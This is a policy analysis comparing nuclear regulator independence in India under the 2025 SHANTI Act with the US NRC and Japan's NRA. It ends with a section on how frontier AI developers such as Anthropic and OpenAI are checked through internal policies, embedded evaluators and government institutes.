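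The board can also make regulations in its own name, which the DAE in practice never let it do under the 1983 order. These regulations go before both houses of Parliament, as the DAE's rules do. But the DAE, whose company runs most of India's reactors, keeps the power to make rules on how the board's inspectors carry out inspections, investigations and searches.

### Who chooses, pays and removes the board

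The board will have a chairperson, one other full-time member and up to seven part-time members. The DAE appoints them on the recommendation of a selection committee that the AEC sets up. The Secretary of the DAE chairs the AEC, so the same official has a leading part in choosing the selectors and appointing the members. The AEC's other members may object to a poor choice of selectors, but the Act does not require the selection committee to include anyone from outside the nuclear programme.

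The chairperson and the full-time member must each be "a person of eminence in the field of nuclear energy". This guards against political appointees who don't know the field, but most people in India who fit the description have worked for the DAE or its companies. A.K. De, the outsider who became the AERB's first chairman, might not qualify under this requirement today.

Terms last three years, and the DAE may extend them by up to three years at a time. The Act sets no limit on the number of extensions, so a chairman still has an incentive to please the department.

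The Act will make the regulator's chairman and members harder to dismiss. Until now the government could appoint a chairman "until further orders". The Act lists five grounds for removal: insolvency, conviction for an offence involving moral turpitude, incapacity, a financial or other conflict of interest, and abuse of office. Anyone facing removal on either of the last two grounds has a right to a hearing. This is an improvement, but the DAE itself decides whether a member has abused the office so badly that staying on would harm the public interest, and a determined Secretary could interpret that ground very broadly.

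The chairperson and members may not work for anyone who holds a licence or a safety authorisation for two years after leaving the board. The IAEA's reviewers had pointed out in 2015 that the AERB had no formal cooling-off rule. The new rule covers only people leaving the board, so an NPCIL executive could join it the day after leaving NPCIL. It also does not apply to the board's ordinary staff, who do most of the inspecting.

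Section 23 lets the board decide how many staff it needs and requires the DAE to provide them. If this had been law in 2012, the AERB would have had a much stronger claim to the 134 extra staff it was still waiting for three years later. But the section sets no deadline, and the DAE sets the salaries. The DAE may also give the board access to research laboratories and technical experts, so BARC will probably keep advising the board.

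The DAE "may" make a grant to the board after Parliament has voted the funds. The board must submit its budget and annual report to the AEC. The DAE must then put the report before Parliament, along with the board's audited accounts, so members will at least be able to see whether the board is short of money.

### Appeals

Under the 1983 order, the AEC made the final decision on appeals. The new Act keeps the first decision on an appeal within the nuclear programme but moves the final decision outside it.

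A company that objects to an order of the board begins by applying to an Atomic Energy Redressal Advisory Council. Despite its name, the Council can issue orders. It has four members, all of whom sit because of their posts:

- the chairman of the AEC, who presides
- the director of BARC
- the chairperson of the AERB
- the chairperson of the Central Electricity Authority, the government's technical body for the power sector

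If the board suspended the authorisation of an NPCIL reactor and NPCIL applied for a review, the head of the DAE, which owns NPCIL, would chair the Council hearing the case. BARC's director, another member, also works for the DAE. The AERB's chairperson would be judging the board's own decision, which is also improper, and the Central Electricity Authority would presumably want the reactor's electricity. The Act does not provide for a tied vote, and the DAE will make the Council's rules of procedure.

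Council orders can be appealed to the Appellate Tribunal for Electricity, a court-like body that will gain up to two members with nuclear expertise, and then to the Supreme Court. This right of appeal protects the board's independence more than any other provision of the Act. If the Council overturned a shutdown for a bad reason, it would have to defend that reason before judges whom the DAE does not employ. The Act allows "any person aggrieved" to appeal, but it is uncertain whether that includes the board. If it does not, an operator could appeal against a Council order but the board could not.

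Appeals also take time, and the Act does not settle whether a reactor must stay shut while the Council considers one. For a safety order, whether the reactor can run in the meantime could matter more than the final judgement.

### Exemptions for defence and for new designs

Section 25 gives the arrangement at BARC a statutory basis. The DAE may exempt substances, facilities, activities and associated premises and areas from the board's authority for national defence and security. It may then create by order one or more other bodies to regulate them. The Act does not require these bodies to be independent of the facilities they regulate, to publish anything or to include an outsider. Their only stated duty is to tell the DAE when a release of radiation exceeds the authorised limits.

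Section 25 is in one way narrower than the 2000 memorandum, which removed all of BARC from the AERB's oversight, because it requires a defence or security purpose. A laboratory that makes medical isotopes should not qualify unless it shares a site with a facility that does. But the DAE judges the purpose for itself, and at a large shared site like Trombay it could exempt many facilities. The new Act also preserves any order made under the 1962 Act that does not conflict with it, so the memorandum may well remain in force, and the DAE can issue another if it does not.

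The DAE may also set up separate regulators "for the design and development of advance nuclear reactor". Such work need not be connected with defence, and the Act does not define an advanced reactor. The section does not expressly remove these reactors from the board's authority. But the separate body could have powers over both safety and licensing, so there would be little point in creating it if the board were to do the same work.

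An untried reactor design is a poor candidate for lighter outside review. Very few people in India understand molten-salt or thorium reactors, and a small panel of these specialists might review one better than inspectors trained on heavy-water plants. The programme's leaders reasoned similarly about the plutonium plant in the 1960s. But the board could hire the specialists itself.

Section 44 contains a further exemption for any plant or material whose risk the DAE considers insignificant. The AEC must approve the exemption beforehand, so the Secretary of the DAE would seek approval from a body that the Secretary chairs.

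### Accidents and what the public may know

The board has fifteen days after a nuclear incident to recommend that the DAE officially notify it. The DAE then has ten days to do so, unless it is satisfied that the threat was insignificant. Official notification informs the public and starts the compensation process. The DAE must appoint an officer to hear claims within thirty days of the notification, and the time limits for claiming run from the notification date.

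The exception for insignificant threats is reasonable in itself, since minor faults such as a leaking valve don't warrant a claims process. But the Act also makes the Central Government liable for damage at installations it owns, and for damage above the operator's liability limit at any other installation. The board can only recommend notification, so the DAE would be deciding whether to start a process that might cost the government a great deal of money.

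The Act is stricter about information than the old rules. When officials refused Ramana's requests for reprocessing costs in 2007, he could at least appeal under the freedom of information law. Under section 39, the DAE may declare information about the design, siting, construction or operation of a power plant restricted if it thinks disclosure would harm national security or the public interest. Documents that applicants submit to the board and mark as commercially confidential can also be restricted. The freedom of information law does not apply to restricted information.

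Section 18 also forbids the board's chairperson and members, in office or afterwards, to "reveal to any person any matter" that they learned in the job. Read literally, this would stop them from discussing their work with their own inspectors, so a court would presumably interpret it more narrowly. Yet it seems to cover what Gopalakrishnan did in 1996, when he spoke publicly about the backlog of safety issues. A future chairman with the same worries would be better protected from dismissal than he was, but much less free to speak.

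### The six tests in 1983 and 2025

The table applies the six tests from the 1983 order to the text of the Act.

| Test | 1983 order | SHANTI Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate functions | Partly passed: the board set standards, but a DAE committee enforced them at running plants | Partly passed: the board makes regulations, authorises and enforces, but the DAE licenses operators, sets electricity tariffs and makes the rules for inspections |
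| Secure terms | Failed: no fixed term and no protection from removal | Partly passed: three-year terms and listed grounds for removal, but the DAE decides on removals and extensions |
| Own budget and staff | Mostly failed: the DAE handled both | Mostly failed: the board sets its staff numbers, but the DAE supplies the people and the grant |
| A superior without conflicting duties | Failed: the board answered to the AEC | Failed: the DAE appoints the board, which sends its budget and annual report to the AEC |
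| Who decides appeals | Failed: the AEC, finally | Partly passed: a council under the AEC's chairman, then a tribunal and the Supreme Court |
| Which facilities the regulator may inspect | Passed on paper: all installations, until the DAE removed BARC in 2000 | Partly passed: civilian power stations, but the DAE may exempt strategic sites and set up other regulators for advanced reactors |

The Act improves the board's position on tenure and appeals, and gives it more power within its field. It does not address the conflict of interest at the top, which the CAG and the IAEA's reviewers both identified. It also gives the board a narrower reach than the original order did.

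### The arguments over the Act

The government presents the Act as a clear advance for safety. Its explanatory note, reproduced in Nuclear Engineering International's *India passes SHANTI nuclear bill*, lists statutory recognition of the AERB among the main benefits. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, says the board can now inspect any nuclear plant and immediately shut it down if it falls short of safety standards. That is mostly accurate for NPCIL's stations and future private ones, but "any" is wrong because section 25 allows exemptions.

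The stronger argument for the Act is that private ownership changes whom the board regulates. A private company will not be the AERB's superior, so the board may find it easier to penalise one than NPCIL. Private owners and their lenders may also come to want a more independent regulator, because the owners will compete with the DAE's own company under tariffs that the DAE sets, and take their disputes to a council that the DAE's head chairs. But the government still puts promotion first when it describes the law. In the Department of Atomic Energy's *Safeguards under SHANTI Act* (2026), a reply to Parliament in January, the minister said that the Act was for "the promotion and development of nuclear energy" and for its safe use.

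A former director of radiological safety at the AERB wrote in the Deccan Herald's *Can AERB power India's nuclear ambition* that the board now has statutory independence but must still demonstrate independence in practice, having long relied on the DAE for staff. According to the column, India's plans could put small modular reactors, which produce up to about 300 megawatts each, at 20 to 30 sites, most of them private. The board will need safety codes for these designs, few of which have ever operated, and lawyers to defend its new fines. It will also need resident inspectors at the plants, since so far it has posted only observers, and only at some sites.

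The board will also have to settle an old argument about how close to a reactor people may live. Advocates of small reactors want to cut the minimum distance from one kilometre to 500 metres. The DAE-SRC once refused to reduce it even to one kilometre. A distance of 500 metres may be safe for a small reactor with good passive cooling, but the developers who propose it will save money on land, so the board will need enough experts of its own to check their calculations.

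According to ThePrint's *What do the SHANTI Act rules say?* (2026), Parliament's standing committee on science and technology questioned the entry of private companies and wanted them to prove their wealth, insurance, competence and operating record beforehand. Those conditions would help keep out reckless operators, but they would not make the regulator more independent of the DAE.

### The draft rules and the position in late 2026

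On 14 August 2026 the DAE published for comment draft rules, which explain how the government will apply the Act, and draft regulations, which contain the detailed safety requirements. Under section 85, the board makes the regulations. Yet the Department of Atomic Energy's *Public Consultation on Draft SHANTI Rules and Draft SHANTI Regulations* (2026) asked the public to send comments on both drafts to a DAE address, and reserved to "the Department" the decision whether to accept them. The board's staff may have written all of the draft regulations, but the promoter was running the consultation on its regulator's first set of regulations under the Act.

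The draft rules provide for a single composite licence to build, own, operate and decommission a reactor. An applicant must still stop at certain points, such as before construction or loading fuel, and show that it has complied so far. These hold points resemble the separate clearances that the DAE-SRC required for Dhruva in the 1980s. They would preserve the main advantage of staged licensing, which is that a regulator can refuse the next step without cancelling the entire project.

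An applicant that has not yet chosen a site or a design may get approval in principle, and can then negotiate with suppliers and buy land. This should help with finance, but the more a company spends before the safety review, the more pressure the board will face to agree.

The draft requires foreign designs to be already approved by the regulator in their country of origin and operating somewhere, World Nuclear News reported. The applicant will still need the board's authorisation, but a short-staffed board may be tempted to rely heavily on the foreign regulator's work. At Tarapur in 1969, according to one insider, India relied on an American licence instead of doing its own safety review.

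In September NTPC, the state-owned electricity company, asked for four changes to the draft rules, including quicker licensing and fewer restrictions on new companies, according to Business Standard's *NTPC suggests four amendments to draft SHANTI rules for nuclear power* (2026). NTPC's complaint about delay is fair if the board has too few reviewers. Hiring more would speed up licensing without weakening the review, but under the Act the board must get them from the DAE.

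Lawyers and journalists still disagree about whether the Act itself is in force. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*, a law firm's summary, says it took effect on 21 December 2025, but that is only the day the Gazette printed it. In August 2026 ThePrint still described the Act as "set to replace" the 1962 law. webindia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted* (2026) reported that the government told Parliament on 23 July that it had granted no private licences and would consider applications only after notifying the rules.

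The rules and regulations were still drafts when the consultation closed on 4 September. It is unclear whether, by early December 2026, the DAE had issued final versions or a notification bringing any part of the Act into force. The DAE will choose the date on which its regulator, the AERB, becomes a statutory one. Until then, the AERB's powers rest on the order that Ramanna signed in 1983.

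## Separation of nuclear regulators in the United States and Japan

The United States and Japan each began with one government body that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and later separated the two roles, the United States in 1974 and Japan in 2012. Their records therefore allow a before-and-after comparison that India's does not. Both countries had a reactor meltdown, the United States after the separation and Japan before it.

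### The US Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It gave the five-member US Atomic Energy Commission three jobs: making nuclear weapons, encouraging companies to build reactors and protecting the public from the hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over regulation, concludes that these jobs "proved to be incompatible" within one agency.

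A company needed a construction permit from the Atomic Energy Commission before it built a reactor and an operating licence before it loaded fuel. The commission's regulatory staff reviewed the site, design and safety features, and a panel of part-time outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed them separately. Both sent recommendations to the commissioners, who made the decision while also trying to persuade hesitant companies to invest. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, said the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation would kill nuclear power at birth.

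An early test came in January 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design meant to produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. While the application was pending, the agency's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that the companies would break ground on 8 August and that he intended to attend the ceremony.

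The regulatory staff were more optimistic than the advisers because the companies had promised further tests. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one for a "conditional" permit. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit on such evidence, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. The agency refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan and offered it to its oversight committee in Congress only in confidence.

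The reviewers had done their job, and the commissioners had understood their doubts but made the wrong decision because they badly wanted the reactor.

Congress considered splitting the agency after this. The oversight committee's staff advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. Indian officials defended in-house review with the same argument. Instead, a 1957 law made the advisory committee statutory, required it to publish its reports on licence applications, and provided for public hearings on every reactor. The agency opposed all three changes but accepted them because they were attached to an insurance bill it wanted.

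*A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983) reports that in 1961 the commission moved its regulatory staff out of the general manager's office and put them under a director who reported directly to the commissioners. Two years later the regulatory staff got their own offices in another Maryland town. The American regulators then had their own staff and offices but shared a superior with the promoters, much as the AERB has since 1983. The important difference from the AERB was that American licensing took place largely in public.

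### The emergency cooling hearings

By the late 1960s, utilities were ordering reactors far larger than any in operation. The advisory committee worried that if one of these lost its coolant, the molten fuel might break through the containment building. Safety therefore depended on the emergency cooling system, which engineers had hardly tested. The agency had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s, but it diverted money from this and other safety research to the fast breeder reactor, despite complaints from the advisers and its own regulatory staff.

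In late 1970 and early 1971 researchers in Idaho ran smaller tests in which they electrically heated a simulated core nine inches long (a power reactor's is 144 inches), let the water escape and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out of the break without reaching the core. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that real systems would fail. But nobody had predicted the result, which cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict such accidents.

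The agency tried to keep the tests secret from the public, and even from its oversight committee, while it wrote interim rules. It had promotional reasons to keep quiet, since utilities were demanding faster licences and the chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. When the news got out, critics called for a halt to licensing, and scientists at the agency's laboratories shared some of their doubts.

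The agency then held hearings on the rules from January 1972 to July 1973. The hearings took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages, and the agency's experts disagreed with one another in front of the press. The final rule, issued in December 1973, made small but important changes to the interim one. The hearings discredited the agency because they showed how it had handled a safety doubt that threatened its plans, not because they proved that American reactors were unsafe.

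Other failures added to the damage. In July 1971 a federal court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the agency's "crabbed interpretation" of a new environmental law made a mockery of it. In 1972 the agency had to abandon a plan to bury nuclear waste in a Kansas salt mine because it had announced the site without a thorough geological study and the state geologist's objections proved correct. Walker and Wellock add that the regulatory staff often imposed strict requirements against the industry's wishes, but that these controversies obscured this work.

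### The split of 1974 and Three Mile Island

Safety was only one reason for the split. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors and presumably do it faster. The Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed on 11 October 1974, created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to regulate and another agency to do research and development. The second agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

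According to NRC (2014), the Act gave the NRC five commissioners, drawn from both parties, and a research office with its own substantial budget. This budget mattered because the old regulators had depended on the promoters to pay for the cooling tests.

Four years after the NRC opened, the country had its worst commercial reactor accident. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Very little radioactivity escaped. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together and passed it on. Although regulation was now separate from promotion, the NRC had also kept its predecessor's assumption that the most likely cause of such an accident was a break in a large pipe.

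After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC issued no full-power operating licence until August 1980. It also wrote stricter rules for training operators, set up an office to study operating data and put at least two resident inspectors at every site. The DAE's review after the accident had less effect, if Gopalakrishnan's account of the backlog is right.

### The charge that the NRC made reactors slow and costly

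An agency that only regulates gets the blame for accidents but not for reactors that are never built, so it may come to demand more safety than is worth the cost. President Trump made this charge in his executive order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. According to the order, the country authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, and only a fraction of that number since. *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that NRC reviews of new reactors could take five years.

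The comparison is weaker than it looks. Licensing had slowed before the split. Between 1965 and 1970 the old agency's caseload grew by about 600 per cent and its regulatory staff by about 50 per cent, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from about one year to more than 18 months. Utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978, so for many years the NRC had few new projects to authorise. Licensing is also only part of the time needed to complete a reactor. The NRC spent about four years licensing two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, and the builders took more than eleven years to finish them.

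But the charge has some merit. Safety rules add to construction costs as well as review times, and some utilities may have stopped ordering reactors because they expected more rules. Congress also took the complaint seriously, and in 2024 it passed the ADVANCE Act to make the NRC more efficient.

### The executive orders since May 2025

Trump's order went much further than the 2024 law. It gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and told it to focus on balancing safety against the benefits of nuclear energy for the economy and national security, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The summary *Executive Order 14300* (2025) adds that the NRC must decide within 18 months whether a new reactor may go ahead and within a year whether an existing one may keep running, and that it must also cut staff. Deadlines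 are compatible with independent regulation, but telling the regulator to weigh safety against the benefits of nuclear energy returns some of the promoter's job to it.

In June 2025 Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson. The law allows a president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump cited none of these. The dismissal, a resignation and an expired term left the NRC for a time with three members, the fewest it can operate with, though it had five again by the end of the year. The American Nuclear Society reports that the NRC also lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff during 2025, including its general counsel and many of its most senior technical experts. The NRC has much better legal protection than India's board, but that protection works only if presidents respect it or courts enforce it.

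Another order of the same day directed the Department of Energy to authorise test reactors outside its national laboratories, with the goal of having at least three go critical by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th anniversary. These reactors do not need an NRC licence. The department inherited the promotional functions of the old US Atomic Energy Commission, so for these reactors the United States has partly reversed the 1974 separation of promotion from regulation.

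The arrangement also affects commercial reactors. In his order on the NRC, Trump told the agency not to revisit risks that the Department of Energy or the military had already addressed in testing a design. The NRC's final rule of 22 October 2026 is more cautious. Applicants may use the test data, but they must still meet every NRC requirement and identify any differences in design, site or hazards, according to the agency's announcement, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). This seems a sensible compromise, because a promoter's laboratory can produce excellent evidence, as the Idaho cooling tests showed, but someone else should judge whether it is good enough.

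The NRC is now licensing reactors faster. In 2026 it approved the country's first small modular reactor, a 300-megawatt unit in Tennessee. On 9 November it issued a construction permit for four reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, on an 18-month schedule. August (2026) reports in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* that the staff finished the safety review a month early and that this was the third advanced reactor project the NRC had cleared that year. The permits suggest that some of the old delay was avoidable, but they provide little evidence about safety so far, since none of these reactors is running and each will need a separate operating licence.

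Most of the rewriting was unfinished as the order's late-November deadline approached. The NRC did not propose its main licensing overhaul, a 553-page document, until the summer (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The October rule was the first major change to its reactor regulations that it had completed under the order. In June, its chairman, Ho Nieh, defended its autonomy, saying that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026).

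Others want firmer protection for the NRC's independence. The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* finds real gains in efficiency but warns that careless changes could undermine the NRC's independence and public confidence, both of which the industry has needed in order to grow. In September a House committee unanimously approved six bills with provisions on independent technical review, staffing and transparency (Finan, *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*, 2026). The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so the balance may shift again.

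### Japan's safety agency before Fukushima

In 2001, ten years before the Fukushima accident, Japan created a distinct regulatory agency, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), with its own head, staff and inspectors. But NISA was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a second body outside the ministry, checked NISA's reviews but could only advise.

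An IAEA team reviewed this system in 2007. It found NISA effectively independent of the ministry's energy branch and suggested that the law could make that independence clearer. Later events give good reason not to rely heavily on the similar verdict the AERB received in 2015.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear station run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and academic. In July 2012 the commission reported that the accident was man-made and blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO".

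The commission found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power, but TEPCO did not prepare for one and NISA did not require it to. When the Nuclear Safety Commission considered whether reactors must be able to survive a long blackout, it asked the operators to explain in writing why this was unnecessary. NISA also learned of measures that the NRC had required after the attacks of September 2001 to keep reactors cool after severe damage, but did not pass them on. The investigating commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident. This is some of the best evidence for separation, because the NRC, a separate regulator, had required the measures, and NISA, which was inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power, had not.

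This evidence is not conclusive, however. The American measures came from a security order issued after a terrorist attack on the United States, which would have led almost any American agency to act. The Kurokawa commission also found that the operators knew far more than the regulators, which would have been a problem whichever ministry housed the regulator. In the English edition of the commission's report, Kurokawa blamed Japanese cultural habits such as reluctance to question authority. If he was right, moving NISA to another ministry or making it independent would have achieved little, though critics objected that blaming culture excuses individuals.

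### The Nuclear Regulation Authority since 2012

In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). It is attached to the environment ministry, but its five commissioners make their own decisions. The prime minister appoints them with parliament's consent. The law also restricted NRA staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. Most of the first staff still came from NISA, because few other people in Japan had the experience.

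The new authority wrote stricter standards in 2013 and applied them to existing reactors. No reactor in the country ran for almost two years, until August 2015, and only 14 of the 54 that Japan had before the accident had restarted by the end of 2024. In 2020, two reactors at Sendai had to shut because their owner had missed a deadline for building anti-terrorism facilities. In November 2024, the NRA rejected a restart for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

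The NRA's oversight has contributed to long delays in restarting Japan's reactors. They produced 101 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Power Technology's *Japan's nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026), roughly a third of their output in 2010. Courts also stopped some reactors that the NRA had approved, and local governments withheld their consent to others. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's largest station, the NRA approved two reactors in 2017, then barred TEPCO from running them for more than two years because of security failures, and the governor's consent took longer still. One of them restarted in early 2026. In November TEPCO postponed the restart of a second reactor there after finding a construction problem, according to *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (Paraskova, 2026).

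The industry complains that reviews it expected to last months have taken years. Opponents of nuclear power think the NRA is too lenient, and point out that it does not judge whether people near a plant could be evacuated. They also think it is becoming weaker. In 2023 its commissioners voted four to one for rules that allow some reactors to run for more than 60 years. The dissenter, Akira Ishiwatari, said that no new scientific finding justified the change. It had also emerged that NRA staff had met trade ministry officials privately beforehand. *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the NRA extended the deadlines for anti-terrorism facilities, which averted a shutdown of the kind it had allowed in 2020. The extension may have been reasonable, but a separate regulator evidently still faces pressure from the government's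 energy policy.

The NRA also still depends on information from operators. Japan Today's *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart* reports that in September 2026 the company withdrew its applications to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, after a scandal over earthquake data and an inquiry by outside lawyers. The NRA had been reviewing one of the applications since 2014.

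Separation probably made Japan's regulator more willing to refuse approval, but it is uncertain how much. The accident, the new regulator and the new standards all came within about two years, so their effects are hard to separate, and the public would have demanded stricter regulation from any ministry.

### Research on agencies with several goals

Two countries are a small sample, but scholars have looked for the same problem in many other agencies. *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), by the Berkeley law professor Eric Biber, draws on economics and political science to argue that agencies will "systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure" when those goals conflict with easier-to-measure ones, because success on the hard-to-measure goals brings fewer rewards. A forest agency, for instance, can count the timber it sells more easily than the wildlife it protects.

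When the US Atomic Energy Commission oversaw nuclear power, everyone could see whether a reactor existed, but whether it was safe was largely a matter of judgement. Walker and Wellock write that the Commission's officials found it easier to assume that safety questions would be resolved than that companies would build reactors. They thought safety was just as important as building reactors, but less urgent. So an agency can neglect safety without anyone in it being corrupt or careless, and appointing better people may not help much.

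Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar at George Washington University, tested the idea on data from a broad set of US federal agencies. His article *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, seemingly mainly because they more often had to take conflicting stances towards the same people, such as both courting and policing a company. However, Congress does not assign programmes at random, so the agencies with the most programmes may have performed worse because their jobs were harder.

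In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Carrigan argues that combining the roles can sometimes be better than separating them, because separate agencies find it harder to coordinate. He uses statistics, a formal model and a detailed study of offshore oil regulation to challenge the common view that combined missions caused the financial crisis, the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the Fukushima disaster. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, combines bank supervision with setting interest rates. Defenders of this arrangement say that supervising banks gives the Federal Reserve information it needs to set rates and to lend in a crisis. Opponents reply that several large banks failed under its supervision.

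Combining roles therefore makes most sense when both roles need the same information and place few conflicting demands on the same people. Nuclear power meets the first condition but not the second, because an agency must sometimes stop the same companies it encourages to build. The conflict is greater in India, where the DAE would be regulating its own company.

A shortage of experts is a better reason for keeping promotion and regulation in one agency, at least for a while. The congressional staff found it persuasive in the 1950s, and it was somewhat persuasive in India in the 1960s. But it weakens as an industry grows and trains more people. By the end of 1974, the year the United States separated the two roles, the country had 233 power reactors in operation, under construction or on order.

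## Who checks frontier AI developers in 2026

An American company does not need a licence to release an AI model, whereas a utility needs one from the NRC before it can load fuel into a reactor. People usually check the model before release, but they have much less power than the NRC's reviewers, and many of them work for the company.

The words "self-regulation" and "oversight" cover four different arrangements. Developers judge their own models by rules they wrote themselves. Outside evaluators work inside the companies by agreement. Government institutes test models, mostly ones that companies volunteer. Laws require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A large developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic deals with all four.

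### Companies that judge their own models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted mainly of conditional promises. If tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, the company had to adopt stricter safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic also promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

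In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which had been the closest thing in the industry to a regulator's refusal. According to Firstpost, the company said it would "no longer abide by" the commitment and blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation when it released the new version. One reason was that the danger levels had turned out to be hard to measure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, partly because stronger models arrive before such trials finish. The company also thought it could not meet the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from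 the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a published list of safety goals, which the company calls nonbinding, and a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, but Anthropic appoints the experts.

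Some of these reasons are good. A company that pauses alone may only give the lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic could also have kept its promise in name by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, and it said openly that it had chosen not to. But a developer is likely to find such reasons persuasive just when a rule is about to become burdensome, and here Anthropic itself decided whether they were good enough. Bhabha's safety orders at Trombay had the same weakness. Anthropic revised its policy three more times by the end of May.

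A regulator can change its rules too. The NRC has been rewriting many of its own since 2025, but it has to publish drafts, invite comments and defend the result in court if someone sues. An AI company needs only its board's approval. At Anthropic, the board has approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who own no shares in the company and elect directors. This arrangement offers some protection, but Anthropic still dropped its promise to pause.

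In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

In-house review has also had real effects. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse, including programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers, though it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed some training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But like the shutdown of the Dhruva reactor, these cases do not show that safety staff could stop something their leaders wanted.

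On paper, OpenAI has a stronger internal check. Its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit above the company, and can halt a release. OpenAI agreed to this arrangement in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to restructure, so the committee's power would be harder to remove than an ordinary company policy. The committee is more independent than the DAE-SRC was, because its members do not answer to the chief executive. But they are directors of a foundation that holds a large stake in the company, and they rely heavily on what the company's staff tell them. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents.

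### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has employee-like access inside a developer, on terms agreed with that developer. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that such evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In private, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company staff watch the evaluators work.

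The worry about secrets is reasonable, because METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and each would pay a great deal to know how the other trains its models. But to judge the risk, an outsider often needs the information a company most wants to protect.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR's staff were getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the six equipment and desks in its offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require redactions.

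Anthropic also said that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet this standard, but it is less obvious that Accenture, another of the chosen evaluators, does. In 2025 the consulting firm announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to corporate clients.

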